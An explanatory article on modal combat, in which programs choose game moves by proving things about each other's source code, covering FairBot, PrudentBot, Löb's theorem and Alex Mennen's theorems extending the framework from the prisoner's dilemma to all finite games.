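# Alex Mennen's extension of modal combat from the prisoner's dilemma to general games

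## What is modal combat, and how is it defined for any finite game?

Modal combat is a framework in game theory in which each player submits a computer program to choose an action. Every program can read the others' source code, and it chooses by proving things about how they will behave. "Modal" refers to modal logic, whose operators mark statements as necessary, possible or, in this case, provable. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) developed the framework for the prisoner's dilemma in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and obtained cooperation between programs that meet only once. Alex Mennen defined modal combat for every game with finitely many players and actions in *Modal Combat for arbitrary games*, a post on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum that most likely dates from late February 2017. Mennen also proved seven theorems there about when such games have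 stable and efficient outcomes.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its equilibria

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide, once and separately, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Typical payoffs are 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so two players who each maximize their own payoff both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

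A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here. It is not Pareto optimal, a term for outcomes that nobody can improve for one player without harming another. A strong Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium from which no group of players can deviate to its members' joint benefit while everyone outside the group keeps to the same strategy. Losses to outsiders do not count against such a deviation, which makes the condition hard to meet in games with three or more players. With two players the only groups are the single players and the pair, so a strong Nash equilibrium is simply a Nash equilibrium that is Pareto optimal. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has none. ("Joint benefit" could mean that every member gains, or that at least one gains and none loses. Mennen's results hold on both readings.)

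In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if that code is identical to its own. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and no opponent can exploit a CliqueBot by defecting while it cooperates. But a CliqueBot defects against any program whose code differs at all from its own, even if the two behave in exactly the same way. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does, but if both programs do this, each simulation contains another and neither program ever finishes.

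The idea behind modal agents is that a proof about a program does not require running it, and the same proof can cover programs whose code looks quite different.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

The formula □φ means that φ is provable in Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can encode statements about its own proofs, so □φ is itself a statement of arithmetic and boxes can be nested. For example, □□φ means that it is provable that φ is provable. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that a contradiction is provable, and its negation ¬□⊥ means that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The laws of □ that hold for every statement φ make up a system called Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL.

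The most important law for modal combat is Löb's theorem, which states that if "□φ implies φ" is provable, so is φ. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "□φ implies φ" only for those φ that it also proves. This is surprising at first, because the implication just means that φ is true if it is provable. When φ is ⊥, the theorem becomes Gödel's result that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency. This limit matters again in the definition of PrudentBot below.

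### FairBot and PrudentBot

The two simplest agents ignore their opponents. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent X cooperates with it:

FairBot(X) = C ↔ □(X(FairBot) = C)

Here X(FairBot) is the action that X takes against FairBot. FairBot cooperates only when there is a proof that its opponent does too, so no opponent can exploit it as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

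Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed using Löb's theorem. This is less obvious, because each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent with that. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. By definition, □A implies B and □B implies A. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both hold. This argument is itself a proof in Peano arithmetic of "□(A and B) implies (A and B)". By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves "A and B", so both programs cooperate. The two programs need not have the same text. They can be in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can even search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems.

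FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which gains it 2 where defection would have gained 3. Barasz and colleagues count this as a flaw, and defend the view with a deliberately silly example. A cold virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital, but almost certainly won't. Map out the payoffs and the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels bound to return the favour by going out and infecting friends. Their improved agent is PrudentBot:

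PrudentBot(X) = C ↔ □(X(PrudentBot) = C) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → X(DefectBot) = D)

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X if it is provable both that X cooperates with PrudentBot and that, if arithmetic is consistent, X would defect against DefectBot. The paper proves that PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot, which fails the second condition.

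### Evaluation by worlds

Löb's theorem handles pairs like two FairBots, but GL also has a routine that works for every pair. It uses a row of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A statement may be true at some worlds and false at others, and □φ holds at world n when φ holds at every world numbered below n. There are no worlds below world 0, so every boxed statement is true there, even □⊥. At world 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at world 0. If □^n⊥ stands for ⊥ with n boxes in front, then by the same reasoning it holds at worlds 0 to n−1 and at no later world.

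This routine works for modal agents because their formulas are fully modalized, meaning that every statement about an agent's action lies inside a □. An agent's action at world n therefore depends only on what happens at lower-numbered worlds. One can work out the actions at world 0, then world 1, and so on without circularity, even though the two agents' definitions refer to each other.

| World | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | DefectBot against FairBot |
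|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | D |
| 1 | C | D | D |
| 2 | C | D | D |
| 3 and later | C | D | D |

At world 0, FairBot cooperates with everyone, because the statement "my opponent provably cooperates" is trivially true when there is no earlier world. Against another FairBot, this cooperation makes the statement true at world 1, so both cooperate there too, which makes it true at world 2, and so on. Induction over the worlds thus replaces Löb's theorem. Against DefectBot, the opponent's defection at world 0 makes the statement false from world 1 onward.

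The agent's real action is the value that persists in later worlds. Early worlds misrepresent arithmetic, since the false statement □^(n+1)⊥ holds at world n. At later worlds, a false statement of this form needs more boxes to hold. Any given formula has finitely many boxes, so these false statements eventually stop affecting its value.

A persisting value always exists. If □φ is false at world n, then φ is false at some earlier world k. Since k also comes before every world after n, □φ stays false from there on. A boxed statement can therefore change its value at most once, from true to false. An agent's formula combines finitely many boxed statements, so the agent's action changes only finitely many times and then settles. *Modal Combat for arbitrary games* uses this fact in its first theorem.

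The worlds also explain why PrudentBot's definition includes the clause "¬□⊥ →". FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 and defects from world 1 onward. Without the clause, PrudentBot would need a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot's cooperation at world 0 would make that boxed statement false at every later world, so PrudentBot would defect against FairBot. It would also defect against itself, since it too cooperates with DefectBot at world 0. The clause makes an exception for world 0, the only world where □⊥ holds. PrudentBot still cooperates with CooperateBot at worlds 0 and 1, but it defects from world 2 onward because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 1, where □⊥ is false.

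Barasz and colleagues prove that the actions of two modal agents against each other follow from their formulas alone, however the programs are written. They also prove that a modal agent acts the same against any two opponents that provably behave the same, so CliqueBot isn't a modal agent. Matches can be computed quickly, and *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a workshop version of the same research by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, points to a Haskell program that does this. The agents as defined, however, need an oracle that determines whether a statement is provable, with no limit on the length of the proof. A realistic FairBot would search all proofs up to some fixed length. If that limit is large enough, two such FairBots still cooperate, by a bounded form of Löb's theorem.

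### Rank, and the lack of a best agent

PrudentBot's definition refers to a second agent, DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues show that such references are unavoidable. They assign each modal agent a rank, the depth to which it tests how others would act against simpler agents put in its place. FairBot has rank 0 because it considers only how its opponent acts against FairBot itself, while PrudentBot has rank 1 because it also considers how its opponent acts against DefectBot.

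Any agent X of rank 0 that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. X's action depends only on what is provable about its opponent's action against X. FairBot provably cooperates with X because X provably cooperates with FairBot, and CooperateBot provably cooperates with everybody. X's formula therefore receives the same input in both cases and gives the same output.

However, higher rank does not lead to a best possible agent. For any two modal agents that ever act differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it penalises the behaviour that makes PrudentBot attractive. Because no agent does best against every opponent, it makes more sense to look for pairs of agents that are good replies to each other, which leads back to equilibria.

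### From one game to all finite games

The 2014 paper ends with a list of open problems, and Mennen's post addresses one of them, which is what happens to modal agents in games more complicated than the prisoner's dilemma. The forum numbers the post just after Scott Garrabrant's *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* of 22 February 2017, which suggests that it dates from the end of that month. Modal combat began at a 2013 workshop hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but Garrabrant's post shows that the institute had shifted its research from proofs to probabilistic prediction in the year or so before Mennen wrote.

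In the prisoner's dilemma, both players have the same two actions, so the original definition could represent an agent's choice with a single formula, true for C and false for D. In a general game, the players may have different actions, and either may have more than two. Mennen therefore defines each modal agent for a fixed position in the game, called its player type, and gives it one formula for each action available to that player.

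Besides its formulas, an agent X for player i has a finite list of tests. Each test is a triple (t, Y, s), where t is another player, Y is an agent for player i, and s is an action of player t. The test represents the statement that player t's agent takes action s when Y plays in position i and all the other agents stay the same. If Y is X, the statement is about the actual match. Otherwise, Y must have a lower rank than X. Because the rank drops with each new agent, nested tests cannot continue forever.

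The formulas are fully modalized and have one variable for each test. GL must also prove that exactly one formula holds, whatever the truth values of the test statements. X takes the action whose formula is true, so this condition ensures that X always takes exactly one action.

PrudentBot fits this definition. When it plays as player 1, its tests are (2, PrudentBot, C) and (2, DefectBot, D), with corresponding statements p and q. The formula for cooperation is □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → q), and the formula for defection is the negation of that formula.

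In a three-player game, player 1's agent can test what player 3's agent would do if a simpler agent took player 1's place, but it cannot replace player 2's agent in the test. Mennen considered letting agents replace the other players too, but left this out because the definition was already long enough. Including it would not have affected any of the results.

A small example shows the formulas at work. Take a two-player game in which both players have the actions a, b and c, and consider an agent that plays a if the other provably plays a, otherwise b if the other provably plays b, otherwise c. It has rank 0 and two tests, p ("the other plays a against me") and q ("the other plays b against me"). Its three formulas are:

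- for a: □p
- for b: ¬□p ∧ □q
- for c: ¬□p ∧ ¬□q

By elementary logic, exactly one of these is always true. The table shows this agent's action against a copy of itself and against two opponents whose actions never change.

| World | Against a copy | Against "always b" | Against "always c" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | a | a |
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 and later | a | b | c |

Two copies settle on a for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. Both play a at world 0, and at each later world both have played a at every earlier one. The outcome depends on the order of the clauses. If both agents put b first, they would settle on b. An agent that puts a first ends up at c against one that puts b first, which is a small case of the bargaining problem that Barasz and colleagues left open.

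The modal combat version of a game is a new game in which each player submits a modal agent for their own position and receives the payoff that the agent earns. For the prisoner's dilemma, this version has strong Nash equilibria. Mennen's example is FairBot against PrudentBot, where the two agents cooperate and each player receives 2. Neither player can do better alone, because the other's agent is unexploitable and the only payoff above 2 comes from exploiting someone. The players also can't do better together, because taking turns at 3 and 0 would average 1.5 with the payoffs given earlier. Players may choose their agents at random, but each submitted agent is deterministic, so the modal combat version of matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium.

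## Do the submitted agents always have a stable outcome?

The modal combat version of the prisoner's dilemma has strong Nash equilibria, which the ordinary game lacks. Mennen counts this among the attractions of modal combat, but *Modal Combat for arbitrary games* shows that not every game gains a strong Nash equilibrium in this way. The modal combat version of matching pennies has no equilibrium of any kind because modal agents can't randomise, and Mennen changes the definition of an agent to fix this. A game about three pirates has no strong Nash equilibrium under either definition, so Mennen settles for a weaker requirement in that case.

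### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads (H) or tails (T). Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. One player's gain is the other's loss, so no outcome is better for both than another, and any Nash equilibrium is also a strong one. The ordinary game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players toss a fair coin and each wins half the time whatever the other does.

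In the modal combat version, a player can still toss a coin to decide between an agent that always plays heads and one that always plays tails. This no longer helps, because the toss comes before the agents read each other. Suppose player 1 submits an agent that plays heads if and only if player 2 provably plays heads. It matches whichever of the two agents player 2 submits, so player 1 wins every time.

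Player 1's agent is just FairBot with heads in place of cooperation. Player 2 can beat it with an agent that plays heads if and only if player 1 does *not* provably play heads:

| World | Player 1's agent | Player 2's agent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H | T | Player 2 |
| 1 | T | T | Player 1 |
| 2 and later | T | H | Player 2 |

At world 0 every boxed statement is true, so player 1's agent plays heads and player 2's plays tails. Player 1's agent plays heads only if its opponent played heads at every earlier world, so it plays tails from world 1 onward. Player 2's agent still plays tails at world 1, because the only earlier move it can respond to is player 1's heads at world 0. It responds to player 1's switch to tails at world 2, and plays heads from then on.

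Arbital's *Modal combat*, an introductory article, uses the same pair of formulas as an example and gives player 1's final move correctly. It mistakenly describes the formula for player 2 playing heads as false. That formula simplifies to ¬□□⊥, which is true from world 2 onward.

### Why no mixture of agents is safe

Mennen's Theorem 1 states that for any probability distribution over modal agents that one player uses in this game, the other player has a strategy that wins with probability as close to 1 as desired.

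A modal agent changes its action only finitely many times from world to world, and the proof relies on this. This is true whatever the opponent does, so a modal agent settles on an action even if its opponent never settles on one.

Mennen then introduces PerseveranceBot, which at each world plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's move at the previous world. Its move at world 0 can be anything. As player 1 it copies the opponent's last move, and as player 2 it reverses it. Suppose it takes player 1's place in the match above and starts with heads. Player 2's agent still plays tails, tails and then heads for good. PerseveranceBot plays heads, tails, tails and then heads for good, so the two match from world 3 onward and player 1 wins. PerseveranceBot beats any modal agent this way, because it plays the winning reply at every world after the one where the opponent settles.

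However, PerseveranceBot is not a modal agent. If both players could submit one, player 1's would copy its opponent's move and player 2's would reverse it, so the pair would cycle through all four combinations of heads and tails forever. Modal agents cannot do that, so Mennen cuts PerseveranceBot off at some world N. The truncated version replies to its opponent's moves up to world N, then keeps playing its reply to the move at world N.

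The truncated version only has to tell finitely many worlds apart, and modal formulas can do this. World k is the only world at which □^(k+1)⊥ is true and □^k⊥ is false. At any later world, the formula

□((□^(k+1)⊥ ∧ ¬□^k⊥) → the opponent plays heads)

is therefore true exactly when the opponent played heads at world k.

For any finite set of opponents, there is some N by which all of them have settled against PerseveranceBot. The version truncated at N then makes the same moves against them as PerseveranceBot would, and beats them all. (Some of these opponents may test how it acts against simpler agents, so N has to be large enough for those matches too, but there are only finitely many.)

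The argument for finite sets extends to arbitrary mixtures. Every modal agent has a finite description, so one can list them all. The probabilities a player assigns to the listed agents add up to 1, so some finite part of the list has more than 99% of the total. A truncated PerseveranceBot that beats every agent in that part wins more than 99% of the time, and the same reasoning works for any other figure below 100%. In a Nash equilibrium, each player would therefore have to win with probability 1, which is impossible because only one of them can win.

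This doesn't contradict Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium, because the players have infinitely many agents to choose from. The game resembles a contest to name the larger number, because every agent settles at some world and the other player can always submit an agent that settles later.

Barasz and colleagues had already found this limit in the prisoner's dilemma. Their agent WaitFairBot_K defects at worlds 0 to K, then acts like FairBot but ignores everything its opponent did before world K. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K if K is large enough. The modal agent has settled on defection by world K, because WaitFairBot_K has acted just like DefectBot until then. This limit makes agents miss some chances to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but it rules out any stable outcome in matching pennies.

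### Three pirates and ten coins

In Mennen's other counterexample, which doesn't involve randomness, three pirates want to divide ten gold coins, and each proposes a division. If at least two propose the same division, it takes effect. Otherwise the coins go overboard.

This game has no strong Nash equilibrium, because two pirates can always agree to take the third one's share. Whatever the strategies are, the two pirates who expect the fewest coins expect at most 6⅔ between them, so they can agree on a division of all ten that gives each of them more. For example, if the shares are 4, 3 and 3, the two pirates with 3 can agree on 5 each. The pirate who now has nothing can then offer one of them 6 and keep 4, and this can continue without end.

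Modal agents don't give the three pirates a stable outcome. Two pirates who want to rob the third can submit agents that always propose the same division, and nothing in the third pirate's program can stop them. Letting the agents randomise doesn't help either. Barasz and colleagues had listed a very similar open problem, in which three agents who can read each other's source code must split a prize by majority agreement. However, LaVictoire and colleagues point to work by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz on prisoner's dilemmas with many players, in which mutual cooperation can be stable even against groups of defectors.

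Mennen felt it was somewhat unfair to count the pirates' game against modal combat, because shifting alliances are a harder problem than getting everyone to coordinate on something that benefits them all, and modal combat was only expected to solve the easier problem. Mennen therefore asks only for a Nash equilibrium that is Pareto optimal, which the pirates' game has. If all three propose a split of 4, 3 and 3, no single pirate can change the result, since the other two still agree, and no other division gives one pirate more without giving another less.

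### Agents that randomise

To deal with matching pennies, Mennen lets the agents themselves randomise. A mixed-strategy modal agent has a finite set of probability distributions over its actions, with one formula for each distribution. The formulas meet the same conditions as before, and the agent draws its action from the distribution whose formula is true.

Each test is also now about whether the probabilities of another player's actions satisfy an inequality between polynomials with whole-number coefficients, rather than whether that player takes a particular action. In matching pennies, player 1's agent could play heads if it is provable that 2x > 1, where x is the probability that player 2 plays heads, and toss a fair coin otherwise. As before, any other agent that an agent uses in a test must have a lower rank.

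All the probabilities on the menu must be algebraic numbers, meaning roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. These include every fraction and √2/2, but not π/4. Mennen restricts the probabilities this way, and the tests to polynomial inequalities, so that every agent can be written down concretely and its behaviour is computable. Most real numbers have no finite description, so an agent that used them could not be written down. Peano arithmetic can decide every polynomial inequality for algebraic numbers, so each test has a definite truth value at each world, and evaluation by worlds works as before. Mennen also requires the payoffs to be algebraic, so the players lose nothing by not using other numbers.

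In matching pennies, each player can now submit an agent that tosses a fair coin. The opponent can read its code, but this reveals only the probabilities, because the toss comes after the agents have read each other's code. Any opposing agent wins half the time, so two such agents are a strong Nash equilibrium.

### An equilibrium always exists

Theorem 5 extends this to all games. The mixed-strategy version of modal combat always has a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises over which agent to submit.

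The proof begins with the underlying ordinary game, which has finitely many players and actions. By Nash's theorem, this game has an equilibrium, possibly with randomised play. The probabilities in that equilibrium might not be algebraic, so the proof needs another step to find an equilibrium in which they are.

A game has a Nash equilibrium if there are probabilities for each player's actions such that no player can get a higher expected payoff by switching to a different action. The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1 for each player. These conditions are all polynomial equations and inequalities, so the statement that the game has an equilibrium is a first-order sentence in the language of ordered rings. Any such sentence that is true of the real numbers is also true of the real algebraic numbers, so the game has an equilibrium with algebraic probabilities. Rational probabilities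 would not always be enough, because in some three-player games with whole-number payoffs, every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities.

Each player then submits an agent that plays its part in this equilibrium regardless of what the others submit. If one player submits a different agent, however sophisticated, the other agents' probabilities don't change. Switching agents is therefore no better than deviating from the equilibrium in the ordinary game, which gains nothing.

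This proof doesn't use the agents' ability to read each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, it produces two DefectBots, which earn 1 each when they could have earned 2. Theorem 5 thus provides stability without the efficiency that made modal combat interesting.

### From a stable outcome to a better one

Theorem 6 recovers much of that efficiency. Suppose that each player i submits an agent Xi, that these agents form a Nash equilibrium, and that some set of mixed strategies in the underlying game would be a Pareto improvement. Mennen picks an improvement that is Pareto optimal in that game. The claim that one exists can again be written as a first-order sentence, so algebraic probabilities suffice. Let Yi be the agent that always plays player i's part in the improvement. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Xi could be DefectBots and the Yi CooperateBots.

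The Yi may not form an equilibrium, because someone might gain by exploiting them, just as anyone can exploit a CooperateBot. So Mennen combines Xi and Yi into an agent Zi, which plays its part in the improvement if it is provable that all the other players play theirs, and otherwise acts like Xi.

When every player submits Zi, the agents all play their parts in the improvement, for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. If one player submits an agent that does something else, the others play their parts in the old equilibrium, where that player can get no more than Xi would have gotten. The improvement gives that player at least as much, so they gain nothing by deviating.

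In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, Zi cooperates if its opponent provably cooperates and otherwise defects. This is the definition of FairBot, so Theorem 6 can be seen as generalising FairBot to all finite games.

Players can easily go back to DefectBot because it ignores what happens at earlier worlds. If their old agents depend on earlier worlds, the threat of going back to them can fail to deter deviations. Suppose that a game has three players, and that the old agents of players 1 and 2 each play b if the other provably plays b, and c otherwise. They settle on b, whatever player 3 does. In the improvement, both are supposed to play a. If player 3 deviates at world 1, players 1 and 2 have already played a at worlds 0 and 1 by the time their agents can react. "The other provably plays b" is then false at every later world, so their old formulas would make both of them play c. If player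 3 does better when they play c than when they play b, player 3 might gain by deviating.

To prevent this, the agents need to ignore the worlds up to the deviation. Mennen does this with relativization, which rewrites a formula so that its boxes apply only to worlds where some condition ψ holds. Every □φ in Xi's formulas becomes □(ψ → φ), and any boxes inside φ change in the same way. Statements about actions don't change, and neither do "and", "or" and "not". Here, ψ is the condition that it is *not* provable that all the other players play their parts.

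If a player first deviates at world k, it is still provable at world k that everyone plays their part, because only the worlds below k count. It stops being provable at world k+1. The condition ψ is therefore false up to world k and true afterwards, so □(ψ → φ) disregards worlds 0 to k. World k+1 takes over the role of world 0, world k+2 that of world 1, and so on. In the three-player example, where k is 1, players 1 and 2 act as follows:

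| World | ψ | With Xi's original formulas | With relativized formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | a | a |
| 1 | false | a | a |
| 2 | true | c | b |
| 3 and later | true | c | b |

With the relativized formulas, players 1 and 2 return to b, which restores the old equilibrium. If Xi tests other players against simpler agents, Mennen modifies those agents in the same way.

The construction works only if all the players aim for the same improvement, and there may be many. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, if player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates 90% of the time, they get 1.8 and 2.1 on average, which is Pareto optimal and better for both than mutual defection. If player 2's agent aims for this outcome while player 1's aims for full cooperation, each finds that the other is not playing the strategy its target requires, and both end up defecting. Barasz and colleagues had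 expected mixed strategies to introduce all the complexities of bargaining. Theorem 6 shows only that a suitable equilibrium exists, so it does not resolve them.

Mennen found it unsatisfying that the theorem's equilibrium is Pareto optimal only among outcomes the players can reach without randomising over which agents to submit. When each player submits one particular agent, each agent ends up with a fixed distribution over actions and draws from it independently of the others, so the players can reach only what independent randomisation would achieve in the ordinary game. If a player instead picks an agent at random, the other agents can read which one it is and adjust their actions to it, which allows the players to coordinate. Mennen saw no good reason to forbid this. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, where exploiting the other player pays 10, it allows both players to average 5, which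 they can't both do by randomising independently.

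## Can players who choose separately coordinate on who gains?

In Mennen's modified prisoner's dilemma, each player still gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. But if one player exploits the other, the exploiter gets 10 instead of 3, and the other player still gets 0. Taking turns exploiting each other would average 5 each, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. Both players would be happy to let a coin flip decide who gets the 10, but they submit their agents separately and have no coin that both can see.

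Two PrudentBots are still a Nash equilibrium in the modal combat version, because nobody can exploit them. They earn 2 each, which is no longer Pareto optimal. If each player instead tosses a fair coin between CooperateBot and DefectBot, they average 3.25 each. More generally, if both cooperate with probability p, each expects

2p² + 10p(1−p) + (1−p)² = 1 + 8p − 7p²

This is highest at p = 4/7, where it equals 23/7 (about 3.29). No pair of independent choices in the ordinary game gives both players more, because too often both cooperate or both defect. To average 5 each, the players have to make sure exactly one of them defects.

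### Four agents that settle who exploits whom

Mennen gives player 1 two agents, X1 and X2, and player 2 two agents, Y1 and Y2. Since □⊥ is true only at world 0, the X formulas ignore the opponent's move at that world, while the Y formulas depend on nothing else:

- X1 cooperates if the opponent has defected at every world so far, not counting world 0: X1(Z) = C ↔ □(¬□⊥ → Z(X1) = D)
- X2 cooperates if the opponent has defected at one or more of those worlds: X2(Z) = C ↔ ¬□(¬□⊥ → Z(X2) = C)
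- Y1, from world 1 onward, repeats the move that the opponent made at world 0: Y1(Z) = C ↔ □(□⊥ → Z(Y1) = C)
- Y2, from world 1 onward, does the opposite of that move: Y2(Z) = C ↔ □(□⊥ → Z(Y2) = D)

In the table, player 1's move comes first in each pair.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and later | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 against Y1 | C, C | C, C | D, C | 10, 0 |
| X1 against Y2 | C, C | C, D | C, D | 0, 10 |
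| X2 against Y1 | D, C | D, D | C, D | 0, 10 |
| X2 against Y2 | D, C | D, C | D, C | 10, 0 |

At world 0, X1 cooperates and X2 defects, so player 2's agent can tell which one it faces. It makes its final move at world 1, and player 1's agent does the opposite from world 2 onward. Player 1 gets the 10 when the numbers match and player 2 gets it when they differ, as in matching pennies. If each player picks one of their two agents with a fair coin, both average 5. Neither can improve their odds by favouring one agent while the other player still uses a fair coin.

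### Sending a message through the early worlds

Theorem 2 generalises this trick to any game. In the modal combat version, players who choose their agents independently can still produce any joint probability distribution over their actions, including one in which the actions are correlated.

In the proof, an agent's moves at the first few worlds can carry a message, because payoffs depend only on the action it settles on. Player 1 prepares one agent for each combination of actions the players could take, and picks among these agents with the probabilities in the desired distribution. At worlds 0 to N−1, the chosen agent uses two of its actions as a binary code for the other players' actions in the combination. From world N onward, it plays player 1's action. Each of the other players submits a single agent that decodes the message and plays the action assigned to it.

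Player 1 can send 2^N different messages using N worlds, so N must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations of the other players' actions. Two other players with three actions each have nine combinations, so four worlds are enough. To send the right symbol at each world, player 1's agent must determine which world it is at. Mennen identifies the world by the smallest m such that ¬□^m⊥ holds, but it should be the smallest m such that □^m⊥ holds. This m is 1 at world 0, 2 at world 1, and so on.

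In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the players need only one world to coordinate. Player 1 tosses a coin to choose between an agent that cooperates only at world 0 (its formula is □⊥) and one that defects only at world 0 (¬□⊥). Player 2 submits Y1, which repeats player 1's move from world 0. Player 1 ends up exploiting player 2 in the first case and being exploited in the second.

If the players don't randomise over which agents to submit, any correlation has to come from something else. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate Tennenholtz's theorem that when each player submits one program and the programs randomise privately, equilibrium payoffs are limited to what independent randomisation can achieve. In this game, that means the two players can't both get more than 23/7. Cooper and colleagues remove this limit by giving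 all the programs access to the same random sequence.

Theorem 2 does not show that the resulting outcome is stable. In the example with one world, only player 1 tosses the coin, and player 1 would do better by always submitting the first agent and collecting 10.

### Making the arrangement stable

The scheme with X1, X2, Y1 and Y2 prevents either player from rigging the coin toss, but it still isn't a Nash equilibrium, because both players can gain by submitting DefectBot. If player 2 submits it, DefectBot defects at world 1, so X1 and X2 both cooperate from world 2 onward and player 2 gets 10 every time. Player 1 gains less by submitting DefectBot, because Y1 defects against it and Y2 cooperates with it, for an average of 5.5.

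The trouble is that DefectBot takes the 10 when it wins and never accepts the 0 when it loses. Theorem 3 fixes this by having the agents check whether their opponent would accept a loss to someone else. Mennen replaces each of the four agents with an infinite sequence, numbered from 0. The formula for the first sequence is

X1_n(Z) = C ↔ □(¬□⊥ → Z(X1_n) = D) ∧ □(¬□□⊥ → (Z(X2_k) = C ∧ X2_k(Z) = D)) for every k < n

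The part before the ∧ is the old formula for X1. The rest requires that, for every k below n, X2_k exploits the opponent. The condition ¬□□⊥ excludes worlds 0 and 1 because the matches in the table above don't settle until world 2. X2_n makes the same check with the agents X1_k, and Y1_n and Y2_n check each other's sequences in the same way. Since no k is below 0, X1_0 is just X1.

This formula refers to X2_k's own action as well as the opponent's, which the definition of a modal agent doesn't directly allow. Barasz and colleagues had proved that every such formula has an equivalent that mentions only the opponent's actions.

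Each player submits agent number n from each of their two sequences with probability (1/20)(0.9)^n, which adds up to 1/2 per sequence. Any two of these agents get the same result as the corresponding two of the original four, whatever their numbers. For example, every X1_n exploits every Y1_m, and every Y2_m exploits every X1_n. Both players therefore still average 5.

DefectBot now does badly. When player 2 submits it, only X1_0 and X2_0 cooperate with it. The others don't, because DefectBot doesn't cooperate with the agents below them. DefectBot gets 10 with probability 1/10 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.9. When player 1 submits it, only Y2_0 cooperates, and the average is 1.45. This works only if the probabilities shrink slowly. If they shrank by a factor r at each step instead of 0.9, player 2 would earn an average of 10 − 9r from DefectBot, which is more than 5 for any r below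 5/9.

To prove that this is an equilibrium, Mennen has to rule out every other deviation too. If player 1 submits an agent X′ that averages more than 5, X′ must exploit one of player 2's agents, since no other outcome gives player 1 more than 2. In the main case, that agent is from the Y2 sequence. Y2 agents cooperate only with opponents that defect at world 0, so X′ must defect there. Every boxed statement is true at world 0, so X′ makes the same move there against every opponent. The Y1 agents cooperate only with opponents that cooperate at world 0, so they all defect against X′.

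Let n be the highest number for which X′ exploits Y2_n. Since Y2_n cooperates with X′, every Y1_k with k below n must exploit X′. This limits what X′ can earn:

| Player 2's agent | Probability | Most that X′ can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Y1_k with k < n | ½(1 − 0.9^n) | 0 |
| Y1_k with k ≥ n | ½(0.9)^n | 1 |
| Y2_k with k ≤ n | ½(1 − 0.9^(n+1)) | 10 |
| Y2_k with k > n | ½(0.9)^(n+1) | 2 |

The total is at most 5 − 3.1(0.9)^n. (The post has 3.15 instead of 3.1, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the proof.) This bound is 1.9 for n = 0 and about 3.92 for n = 10, and it approaches 5 from below as n grows. If there is no highest n, all the Y1 agents exploit X′, which can then earn at most 10 half the time. To exploit more agents from one sequence, X′ must lose to more agents from the other, so it can never gain overall.

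The case where X′ exploits an agent from the Y1 sequence is a mirror image of this one. Mennen writes that the argument for player 2 is similar. The difference is that an agent submitted by player 2 can exploit members of both X sequences, as DefectBot does. If it exploits X1_a and X2_b, then a and b must be equal, because each of these agents cooperates only if every lower-numbered agent in the other sequence exploits the opponent. All the agents numbered below a then exploit the deviating agent, and all those above a defect against it. It can average at most 1.9(0.9)^a, so no deviation of this kind does better than DefectBot. An agent that exploits members of only one X sequence can't average more than 5 either, since it has to accept losses to the other.

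### Why the ranks cannot stop anywhere

X1_n and its counterparts test their opponents against agents with lower numbers, so the ranks increase without limit along each sequence. Theorem 4 shows that in every Nash equilibrium of this game, a player who averages more than 2 must submit agents of unboundedly high rank, so a simpler equilibrium with only a few agents can't give any player such an average.

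Suppose instead that such a player uses only agents up to some rank, and let X be one with the highest rank. (Agents that provably always act alike count as the same agent here.) In equilibrium, every agent that the player submits with positive probability must do equally well, so X also averages more than 2. It must therefore exploit some agent Y that the other player sometimes submits, and Y gets 0 in that match. Mennen constructs an agent Y′ that defects against X but otherwise gets almost the same results as Y. Since Y′ gets at least 1 against X, the other player gains by replacing Y with Y′, which contradicts equilibrium.

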